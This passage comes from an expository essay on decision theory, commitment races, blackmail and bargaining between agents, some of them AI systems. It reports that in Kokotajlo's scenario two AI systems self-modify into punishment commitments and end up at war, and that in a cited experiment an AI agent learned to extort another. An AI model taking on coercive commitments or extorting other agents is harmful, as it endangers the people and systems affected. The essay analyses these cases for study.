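Under these assumptions, the players can reach any possible payoffs that give each player, knowing her own information, at least what she could expect if the others punished her. This includes all the efficient outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the equilibrium, each player reveals her information only to those who have submitted the agreed devices. If one player submits something else, the others still share their information with each other but not with her, because the punishment may work only if she is uncertain.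 In an earlier model by Forges, players could not prove what they knew, so the equilibria also had to give them no reason to lie.

The program DiGiovanni and Clifton propose doesn't require identical devices, but players can exploit it slightly because it sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does so with 1% probability at each step, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

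Sharing a program may reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. They acknowledge that no present institution or AI system is this transparent.

### Contracts as shared computations

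Agents may not need to understand each other so fully. Suppose two agents can each produce either one unit of what the other wants or half a unit of what she wants. If both produce for each other, each gets 1. If both produce for themselves, each gets 0.5. If only one produces for the other, she gets nothing and the other gets 1.5.

One proposal is for the two agents to let a small program that both can run make this decision. The program takes both agents' situations as input and returns an instruction for each. The instructions fit together because they come from the same calculation, whoever runs it. On this view, the program serves as the contract between them. Laws and social norms work similarly when many people let the same rule guide a narrow part of their behaviour.

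Each agent has to give the program this control before she sees her instructions. If she obeyed only when she liked the result, the other agent would have little reason to rely on her. She can keep control of everything else she does, and the other agent doesn't need to understand the rest of her reasoning.

He needs to know whether she will obey, and she needs to know whether his obedience depends on hers. She gives up 0.5 by obeying and gains 1 if he obeys, so by Finnveden's rule she should obey only if doing so raises the probability that he obeys by more than one half. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly can trade in small steps and check each step, but agents with no contact can't.

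A defender of the proposal can reply that the program should take this into account, perhaps by telling agents to produce for each other only if enough of them are likely to obey. But the program would then need a good estimate of how many agents obey it, and the fact that they can all run the same calculation doesn't provide one.

### When no message can pass

Without messages, agents also have to arrive at the same contract independently. Schelling describes a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Both go to the Lost and Found, because each expects the other to find it the obvious place to meet. Two mathematicians who know each other's profession might look for a geometrically unique spot. Schelling thinks mathematical solutions to bargaining problems, including Nash's, may work in the same way. They can guide players who see each other as mathematicians, but may not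 guide others. That weakens Treutlein's suggestion that Nash's solution could guide distant agents, unless those agents have reason to think the others know it and find it natural.

Earlier knowledge can take the place of a message. Suppose a part of the universe is about to move permanently out of reach. Before it does, a follower of FDT learns that a reliable predictor there will give $1,000,000 to charity if it predicts that she will burn $1,000, and only $1,000 otherwise. If she cares enough about the charity, she has a reason to burn the money, although nobody there will ever see her do it. Merely imagining this predictor would not give her the same reason, because she could just as easily imagine another that rewards her for keeping the money.

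Contact may also be possible in only one direction at a time. An agent may commit to a policy while it is simple enough for others to read, and later become too complex for them to follow. They can act on the commitment they saw, and the agent can check what they did once it can observe or model them. But they have to trust that the agent will keep its commitment as it becomes more complex.

Agents who have never been in contact each have to work out, from their own model of the other, what a message would have told them. They can discover threats this way as well as offers. For example, a kidnapper who can't send his demand may still influence someone who works out what he would have demanded.

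## When does knowing about a dependence make an agent worse off?

An agent can lose by having an accurate model of someone else. If a kidnapper cannot send his demand, for example, he has no hold over a family that never works out what it would have been. Free information does no harm on average to someone who is dealing only with nature. A walker can always ignore a weather forecast, and the rain doesn't depend on whether she reads it. But another agent may act differently because it expects her to know something.

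The game of Chicken shows how this can hurt her. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | Each gets 3 | She gets 2, he gets 4 |
| She goes straight | She gets 4, he gets 2 | Each gets 0 |

Suppose one driver in a game of Chicken commits himself to going straight by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, and the other driver sees him do it. If she is a best responder, she takes his commitment as given and picks the act with the highest payoff for her. Swerving gets her 2 and going straight gets her 0, so she swerves and he gets 4. If she couldn't see him throw out the wheel, doing so would not change her choice.

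Once the wheel is gone, she is better off knowing, because she can avoid a crash. Her belief is true and swerving is her best response. She still loses, because he could foresee that she would find out and swerve, which made it worthwhile for him to commit.

Suppose she will go straight unless she learns of a commitment, which happens with probability *ℓ* if he makes one. He gets 4*ℓ* on average from committing and 2 from swerving, so he commits only if *ℓ* is above one half. She therefore gets 4 when *ℓ* is 0.4, because he swerves, but only 1.8 on average when *ℓ* is 0.9, because he commits. Her ignorance helps her only because he expects her to go straight when she knows nothing. If he expected her to swerve, he would go straight anyway. He also has to know that she is hard to inform, just as the seller knows that Schelling's buyer cannot receive letters.

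### Commitment races

If both drivers can commit, each wants to do so before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this is a danger for any agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats when resisting would leave them worse off.

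Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate how giving in attracts threats. A researcher has the source code of an AI system that trades shares, so he can predict what it will do. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the system can stop it only by paying him $100 million within a day. A system that follows CDT pays, because it would lose more in the crash. The researcher is very cautious and releases the virus only if he is sure of payment. Even if he cared only about his average return, he would release it only if the chance of payment were above 60%. The system therefore faces the demand only because he can tell that it would pay.

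A concern for reputation often prevents this. A child may refuse to hand over her lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes can be too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for that concern to protect an agent. He adds that committing first can bring a large advantage even in repeated games where reputation matters.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in the order of learning. Suppose Bob will make a commitment on Friday. On Monday, Alice works out what it will be and chooses her best response. Although she acts four days earlier, Bob wins the race because her choice responds to his, and not the reverse. Agents who never meet can therefore be in a race too. Each has to decide how long to think before committing, and by thinking longer it may choose a wiser commitment or discover what the other has committed to. He regards becoming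 updateless as an especially important case because it resembles making many commitments at once.

Two agents who make commitments without knowing about each other can both lose. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up at war.

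These standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $100, but Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of the most they could get, or about $67 for Alice and $33 for Bob. If Alice insists on $67 and Bob on $50, their demands add up to $117, and each thinks the other is asking for more than is fair. If each used the other's standard instead, they would claim only $83 in total.

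One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they have a reason to wait and think, but the advantage of committing early will push them to act sooner than they otherwise should. When they commit, they may know less about bargaining than people do now. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that an AI system might commit itself simply by changing its code, might find it easier to convince others of the commitment, and might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

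### When the better predictor loses

Being able to predict others can have the same effect as seeing the steering wheel. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human plays against a program that follows updateless decision theory and can fully simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

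The human doesn't understand the program in detail, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will predict this and write 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. She writes 9 and gets $9, while the program gets $1.

The prediction needn't be perfect. If the program predicts her number correctly with probability *p* and otherwise writes 5, writing 9 earns her an average of 9*p* dollars. Writing 5 earns her $5 for certain, so 9 is better when *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

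*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a choice between small numbers, and its commenters note that the resulting game resembles Chicken. One remarks that God would lose at Chicken, since he would foresee that his opponent would not swerve. Another objects that the human is a perfect predictor too, because she correctly infers that the program will write 1. But she infers how the program's number depends on hers and uses this to choose, whereas the program simulates her choice and then treats it as fixed.

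The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem when the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can reason about her in general terms. It expects her to work out its prediction and then treat the contents of the opaque box as settled. Taking both boxes will then look better to her whatever the opaque box contains, so the predictor leaves it empty. She works out that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She could have had $1,000,000 if the predictor had expected her to take one box without working out its prediction.

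*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal version in which both sides search for proofs. The agent can search every proof in Peano Arithmetic. The predictor considers only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that everything provable in Peano Arithmetic is true. The agent looks for a proof that some act would earn her $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and acts on the first proof she finds. The predictor can reason about her as follows.

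1. Suppose I fill the box. The agent can trace my whole search, so she will prove that the box is full.
2. She will then prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, which is the first thing she looks for, and take both.
3. Suppose I leave the box empty. She will prove that it is empty, and therefore that taking both earns $1,000.
4. She will find no proof of anything better, so she will again take both.
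5. She therefore takes both boxes in either case, and I should leave the opaque box empty.

The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods, so that the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search. She can now prove that she takes one box if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that she does. She knows that everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, so if it proves that she takes one box, she does. Conversely, if she takes one box, Peano Arithmetic can prove it by tracing her program step by step. The predictor fills the box when it finds such a proof, so she can prove that taking one box earns $1,000,000. She takes one box and finds it full. She has proved how the prediction is related to her choice without first working out what the prediction is.

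The losing agent could do better by declining to simulate the predictor, as long as the predictor could tell that she would decline. This would solve the individual problem, but a general decision theory would also need a rule for when an agent should stop thinking. The versions of updateless decision theory under discussion when the problem arose had no such rule.

Some critics say there is nothing to solve, because the prediction in this problem doesn't depend on what the agent decides. To them the predictor is like a rock, so she might as well take both boxes. The reply is that the predictor reasons about her, and leaves the box empty because she is the kind of agent who simulates her predictor and then responds to the result. A different way of using her computing power would have led to a different prediction.

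A predictor can also take advantage of an agent by telling her its prediction. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, more than one prediction may turn out to be correct once the agent hears it, and the predictor can choose among them. Suppose a predictor plays Chicken against a best responder. If it tells her that it expects her to swerve and is therefore going straight, she will swerve. If it tells her that it expects her to go straight and is therefore swerving, she will go straight. Either statement would be accurate, but the predictor gets 4 from the first and only 2 from the second.

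### Bargaining over a fact of logic

An agent might try to protect itself by acting as if it didn't know something it had worked out. Dai presents a difficult case in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up in control of the universe. Omega, an honest predictor, explains that it calculated the millionth digit of π and found that it was odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the paperclip maximiser in charge. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staple maximiser in charge.

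The paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and finds that it is right. The staple maximiser then asks for control. It argues that, before either of them knew the digit, they would have agreed that whoever ended up in charge should hand the universe to the other. For the paperclip maximiser, this deal would have been worth

0.5 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips,

compared with

0.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips

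if each kept whatever it was given. Now that it knows the digit, handing over control means giving up 10¹⁰ paperclips for nothing.

One of Dai's commenters observes that learning the digit lowers the paperclip maximiser's prospects whether the digit is odd or even. The paperclip maximiser can make 10¹⁰ paperclips if the digit is odd and gets none if it is even, because the staple maximiser then has no reason to share. While neither side knew the digit, the paperclip maximiser could expect 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips.

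This resembles counterfactual mugging, with a digit of π in place of a coin. One argument for honouring the deal is based on what the agent would do if it were designing a successor before it had the computing power to find the digit. If it accepts bets on unknown digits at even odds, it should prefer a successor that pays, just as it would with a coin. If an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to do, it should still pay after calculating the digit.

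The argument against this is that the digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have come out differently. Both agents can calculate the digit and use it to decide what to do. The universe run by the staple maximiser is then impossible, so the paperclip maximiser gains nothing by making it better. The commenter who defended this view later withdrew it and said he no longer knew how to make decisions in such problems.

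Dai also asks how far an agent must take this pretence. If it should honour deals it would have made without knowing the millionth digit of π, perhaps it should also honour those it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staple maximiser is wrong, it seems that the two should refuse the deal even before they know the digit, when both expect to gain from it.

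One compromise is to be updateless about observations but not about the results of calculations. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in many ordinary Newcomb-like problems. It loses in cases like Dai's, but these may be rare in practice.

Two people building an AI system together face a more ordinary version of the problem. They could decide now how much weight the system should give to each person's goals, without knowing how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can serve each of them. Or they could have the system set the weights later, using an agreed bargaining rule and better information. If they wait, each will know more about what they would give up in a compromise, and one of them may no longer want the compromise that both would have accepted earlier.

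### Choosing not to know

Economists have studied simpler cases in which a negotiator gains by not knowing the other side's situation. Schelling argued that an uninformed bargainer can have an advantage over an informed one, because the informed one sees that she must make a concession or lose the deal. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, tested this idea in an experiment. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept or reject the chosen one. One offer always paid the proposer more. Chance determined which offer was better for the responder, who always knew which it was. The results confirmed Schelling's conjecture.

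The proposer's ignorance may help him here for a further reason that doesn't apply in Chicken. If he knowingly picks the offer that is worse for the responder, she may reject it out of resentment. She has less reason to resent a proposer who couldn't have known, but that would protect him only if she believed he was ignorant.

People can also choose ignorance when information is free. Schmid and Hilbe (2021), in *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction*, propose two simple models in which this behaviour evolves among players who care only about their own payoffs. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, consider a designer who decides what private information to give to several players, who can publicly refuse to look at it. If the designer ignores this possibility, the outcome may differ greatly from the intended one, even when the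 designer only wants to maximise the players' payoffs.

An agent can easily refuse information publicly when it is in an envelope, because others can see that the envelope is still sealed. This is harder when the agent could get the same information by thinking, because the others may have no way to check that it hasn't worked out what they are going to do.

### Adapting to another player

A best responder can be open to this kind of pressure without seeing a commitment, if it learns from experience what the other player rewards. Suppose two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects). One player always defects after the other has defected, and cooperates 60% of the time after the other has cooperated. A player who adapts to this will find that always defecting earns 1 a round, alternating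 between defecting and cooperating earns 1.1, and always cooperating earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. She therefore cooperates every time, while the other player averages 2.4. Game theorists call this extortion, because her best response gives the other player most of the gains.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one AI agent can learn to extort another. They first trained an agent in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a wide variety of simple opponents, each with a fixed probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent learned to work out what kind of opponent it had and adapt to it within a single game. The researchers then stopped this agent from learning between games and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to push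 the first to cooperate on unequal terms and took a larger share of the reward.

So adapting to another player exposed an agent to extortion. But when the researchers trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative, because each could still adapt and the other could push it towards cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate when they played half their games against the simple opponents and half against another learning agent, without being told which kind of opponent they faced.

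The agents ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing. They no longer had to infer anything from their opponent's behaviour, so they had less reason to learn to adapt during training, and other agents can't shape the behaviour of a player that doesn't adapt. The agents also ended up defecting when they trained only against another learning agent, without the simple opponents. In these experiments, cooperation depended partly on agents being open to influence.

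The experiments used small models and a repeated game, in which each player's actions could causally affect what the other did next. They don't show that two agents who choose once, without any contact, would also move from extortion to cooperation. Such agents, like two drivers who have both thrown out their steering wheels, have no later round in which to adjust.

### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay, argues that highly capable agents would have plenty of time to think before committing. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side and reads that side's commitment, and before it becomes too complex for others to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, because an agent can put off looking at the other side for as long as it likes.

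The essay also describes commitments that would limit the damage if both sides asked for too much. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, and then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the final percentage that each receives, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*), so *x* = 47.

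Each has lost only three points compared with an even split. The second penalty is there to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% from anyone who asked for only 30% and still get 49% from everyone else.

The damage grows quickly as the demands move further apart. If each side demands (50 + *k*)% and applies the same penalties, each ends up with (50 − 3*k*)%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20% and they destroy the remaining 60% of the pie. The proposal therefore relies on the two sides having similar ideas of what is fair. According to the essay, superintelligent agents can be expected to have similar ideas, but the two standards in Kokotajlo's example would be too far apart.

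The essay's author soon became less confident in the argument, which assumes that an agent can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to come under its influence. That may be hard, because choosing a good commitment involves thinking about who else is likely to be bargaining.

Three days later, the author pointed out what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent commits to refusing unfair demands, but will yield to an opponent who irrevocably committed to one before learning about this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it could not have encouraged an opponent who didn't know about it. It also avoids a fight. But if many agents reason this way, those who make ruthless commitments without looking at anyone else will do well, and the race starts again. The author still thinks the pie rule could keep small disagreements from becoming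 disasters.

A commenter on the essay argues that an agent who turns itself into a rock has not escaped the bargain, because the other side can treat the earlier decision to become a rock as its real opponent. If agents often did this, others would come to expect it and stop making allowances for rocks. The argument only works if the earlier decision depends in some way on how others would respond. The author at first thought this was impossible when the earlier agent was too simple to simulate the others, but then suggested that even a complex agent may rely on simpler rules that the earlier agent could imagine.

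### Delaying commitments

Agents with a shared institution could also change the rules so that a hasty commitment does less harm. Under the boomerang protocol, they register their commitments with a system that everyone trusts to record the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. An agent can withdraw its commitment until a fixed delay ends, when the commitment becomes binding. Each agent submits a sealed final decision before its delay ends. This decision can depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent's delay ends earlier.

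Suppose that in a game of Chicken, Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. They would crash without the protocol's delay, but during it Bob can submit the decision "if Alice does not withdraw, I withdraw". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves, and with the earlier payoffs she gets 4 and he gets 2, instead of 0 each.

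The delay also gives them time to find a better arrangement. Suppose each would lose 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and a driver who swerves hits a hedge and loses 20. Bob could offer to stop, declare Alice the winner and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. An additional rule lets Alice make her withdrawal depend on Bob later committing to this offer, so she doesn't have to give up her advantage before he is bound.

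The protocol still rewards whoever registers first, so the drivers will race to register. Bob could also ignore the option to withdraw and insist on going straight, hoping Alice will lose her nerve. The sealed decisions are supposed to stop either driver from making a threat credible before the delay ends, but Bob might get around this by announcing his decision and paying a reliable third party to submit it for him.

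The hardest part of the protocol would be stopping agents from making binding commitments outside it. An agent that is faster or more ruthless than the others has little reason to join, so the protocol's supporters suggest setting it up before anyone knows who will have that advantage. Distant agents who can only model each other have no shared system for registering commitments, and one of them may already have worked out what the other would commit to.

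## Can an agent model a dependence correctly and still refuse to be manipulated by it?

How someone responds to a threat may affect both what the threatener does next and whether he threatens her at all, since he may predict her response beforehand. A best responder considers only what he will do next, so she gives in whenever that is less bad for her than the harm she would suffer by refusing. A threatener who can foresee this has a reason to target her.

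This suggests that an agent can understand a threat without giving in to it. The best responder correctly predicts what the threatener will do next, but she ignores how his decision to threaten depended on her. An agent who considers both dependences can accept that he will carry out the threat and still refuse, if people who refuse receive few enough threats.

### Blackmail by a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss mechanical blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it. He doesn't want to risk publication, so he starts the program only if he predicts she will pay. The program then notifies her by letter.

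Like the trading system threatened with a computer virus, followers of CDT and EDT pay, so the blackmailer can threaten them safely. A follower of FDT agrees with them about what the program does, but she also takes into account why the blackmailer would start it. She considers what would happen if her function returned "pay" on receiving the letter, and finds that she would almost certainly get the letter and lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", she would almost certainly never get the letter. She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone.

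A small enough chance of error doesn't change her choice. Suppose there is a 0.0009 probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000. She refuses even after receiving the letter, although she knows that he has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the probability were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay.

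Some blackmailers may not try to predict anyone. Suppose a share *u* of them threaten their targets regardless and always carry out the threat if they get no money, while the rest threaten only people who would pay. For someone whom one blackmailer is considering as a target, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs

*u* × $1,000,000.

Refusing is the better policy only when *u* is less than the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm, which in this case is 0.001.

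| Demand | Harm if the agent refuses | Refusing is better when *u* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| $100 million | $150 million | 0.667 |

The last row uses the figures from the trading system and the computer virus, and there the system should refuse even if more than half of those who might threaten it would do so whether or not it would give in. But when a small demand comes with a large threat, an agent needs to be very sure that blackmailers won't threaten those who refuse. To be 95% confident that *u* is below 0.001, she would have to see about 3,000 blackmailers without finding one who would threaten a refuser. FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing all blackmail, and a predictor who knows her estimate of *u* can keep his demand just low enough for her to pay.

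An agent can also lose money by seeing a dependence that isn't there. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

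A follower of EDT pays, because once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. But her response affects only when the letter arrives. If the chance of termites is 10%, people who pay lose an average of

0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

and people who refuse lose $100,000. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse.

### Whose choice is treated as fixed

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong presents a model, based on Yudkowsky's ideas, in which the blackmailer's advantage comes from how each side reasons about the other. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess, which would leave each of them 100 worse off. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. He chooses a tactic, which is a rule for what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. For each tactic, he assumes she will know he has adopted it and respond in the way that is best for her.

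| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's payoff if she responds this way | Baron's payoff if she never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal the affair | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −100 |

The baron chooses blackmail because it earns him 10. He could also threaten to burn down his palace, since he doesn't expect to have to carry it out. But if he knew the countess would never pay, blackmail would cost him 100 and he would do better to keep quiet.

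Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's term "superior epistemic vantage" for the baron's position. The baron works out how the countess's choice would vary with his tactic, while she treats his tactic as a fact that she can't influence. They can't both be in this position, because each would have to treat the other's choice as both fixed and dependent on their own. The countess's brother could protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, but only if the brother has the same advantage over the baron.

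One reader asks why the countess couldn't have committed to never responding to blackmail. Another replies that whoever commits first wins, since her commitment is useless if the baron has already made his. A third objects that "first" means little for agents whose source code has always determined what they will do. On that view, the baron needs to know what her code implies, and it doesn't matter when she discovered it. But his code might equally imply that he will blackmail her whatever hers implies.

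### Is it rational to refuse once the threat is real?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, but not infallible. The victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. She probably wouldn't have received the threat if she were the kind of person who refuses, but she has already received it and can no longer avoid it.

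He also notes an oddity in how FDT evaluates refusing. Most of the benefit comes from situations in which the blackmailer never makes the threat and the agent has nothing to refuse, so FDT can recommend an act because of what happens when the agent doesn't perform it.

The size of the demand also matters. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, paying costs $1, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average, so even a follower of FDT would pay. She and Schwarz disagree only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

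A defender of refusing can reply by comparing people who refuse with people who pay. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer's error rate is 0.0009 and he considers a million refusers and a million payers. The 900 refusers who receive a letter do terribly, but refusers as a group lose $900 million, which is less than the $1 billion that payers lose.

Schwarz could use the same figures to compare only people who have received the letter. Of these, those who pay end up $999,000 better off than those who refuse. He accepts that it makes sense for an engineer choosing which agent to build to count the effects of the agent's dispositions. But the best design depends on the environment. For example, if someone is waiting to punish agents who use FDT, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

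Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every environment. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They don't yet have a formal definition of fairness.

Schwarz suggests also protecting an agent by changing what she wants. A follower of CDT with enough pride would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit. In the mechanical case, she would refuse if defying him were worth more than $999,000 to her. This would deter a blackmailer who knew how she felt, and refusing would also be her best act once the letter arrived. But unless her pride varied with the situation, she would also refuse when most blackmailers threaten people regardless of how they would respond, and then refusing would gain her only satisfaction.

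### Threats and offers

An agent who refused every demand for money would be unable to trade, but she may not be able to tell from the payoffs alone which demands are threats. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she will press it unless he gives her $1,000. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Both are better off if he pays, just as a buyer and a seller can both benefit from a sale.

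People usually distinguish blackmail from trade by comparing each with a default in which the other party does nothing. A blackmailer leaves his victim with two options that are both worse than the default, while a trader offers something better. But in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov points out that the victim knows the default won't happen, because the blackmailer has already made his demand. If she could choose any baseline, she could even count the blackmailer's not blowing up her car as a gift.

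Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is just the label people give to situations where their intuition tells them not to cooperate. If so, the advice not to give in to blackmail leaves the hard part, recognising when to refuse, to intuition.

One of Nesov's commenters suggests distinguishing threats from offers by asking what the other party would do if he thought his target didn't respond to incentives. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. He is making a threat if he would otherwise have rescued the child for free, and an offer if he doesn't care about children. But if someone who enjoys blowing up cars demands money to leave a car alone, the test classifies that as an offer too, because he would have blown up the car anyway. The test also gives people a reason to become sadistic, so that their threats will count as offers.

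*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a similar baseline, which is what each party would do if he simply maximised his own utility. Its counterexample is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist wouldn't help by default, so the law would count as extortion, although most people benefit from it.

Another suggestion is that extortion means demanding payment for something one ought to do for free. This definition explains why the passer-by's demand seems wrong even if he doesn't care about children, but it works less well when people disagree about their duties. For example, when firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people.

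A third test is whether the agent wants the other party to choose her. She would want a trader to choose her but a blackmailer to choose someone else. This test relies on the right dependence, because giving in to blackmail attracts more blackmail and accepting good offers attracts more good offers. But the result still depends on what would have happened otherwise. The child's parents would be glad to meet the greedy passer-by if nobody else were around, but not if he had taken the place of someone who would have helped for free.

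An agent who chooses between policies may not need to label a demand as a threat or an offer. She can instead ask how the other party treats people who would refuse. A car dealer doesn't give them a car, a predictor leaves them alone, and the man who enjoys explosions blows up their cars, so she has a reason to refuse the predictor but not the other two. The treatment of refusers replaces the baseline, and she can at least try to estimate it, although the other party may try to mislead her about it.

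### Refusing part of the time

In many bargains, both sides want an agreement and the danger is that one will take nearly all the gains. Suppose $10 is at stake in an ultimatum game and the players can use only whole dollars. In the standard analysis, the proposer should offer $1 and the responder should accept. But a proposer who foresees that the responder will accept $1 has no reason to offer more.

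She could reject every offer below the $5 that she considers fair. The trouble is that if he honestly thinks $4.99 is fair, they both get nothing over a difference of one cent. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a compromise that Yudkowsky suggested. (Logical decision theories are a family that includes FDT.) The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

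(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

If the proposer keeps $6, an acceptance probability of exactly 5/6 would earn him $5 on average, the same as a fair offer. The exponent makes the probability slightly lower, so keeping $6 earns him slightly less than a fair offer would.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 0.832 | $4.99 | $3.33 |
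| $3 | 0.712 | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 0.552 | $4.97 | $0.55 |

When the proposer makes a low offer, the responder loses much more than he does. The rule is meant only to ensure that he gains nothing by offering less, so this isn't a flaw. The rule also keeps losses small when the two disagree only slightly. For example, if he offers $4.99, she accepts about 99.8% of the time.

The rule needs adjusting if the other side still gets something when the deal fails. Let *F* be the share that she thinks is fair for him, *K* the amount that he wants to keep, and *D* what he gets without a deal. To leave him no better off than a fair proposal would, she should accept with a probability of at most

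(*F* − *D*) / (*K* − *D*).

In one of Arbital's examples, two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. One thinks that each should get 6 every three rounds, but the other asks for 7. Without an agreement, each would get 3. If the first player accepted with a probability of (6 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.75, the second would average 6, the same as under the fair split. The first player therefore accepts with a probability of 0.74, and the second averages only 5.96.

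Such a small penalty doesn't deter low offers if even a small share of responders accept anything. Suppose a share *g* of them accept an offer of $1 and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. Offering $1 earns the proposer an average of 9*g* + 4.97(1 − *g*) dollars, which is more than $5 when *g* is above about 0.7%. If the rest instead accepted the $1 only a third of the time, offering it would earn more than $5 only when *g* was above one-third. But a harsher rule destroys more value when two people honestly disagree about what is fair.

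The proposer also has to know how the responder will react, and the responder has to be willing to turn down $4 after the proposer has offered it. Schwarz's objection to refusing blackmail therefore applies here too.

### When two sides disagree about what is fair

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky considers two agents who each have their own idea of fairness and don't want to reward greed. They play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it is fair to get 13 himself and leave 11 for the first.

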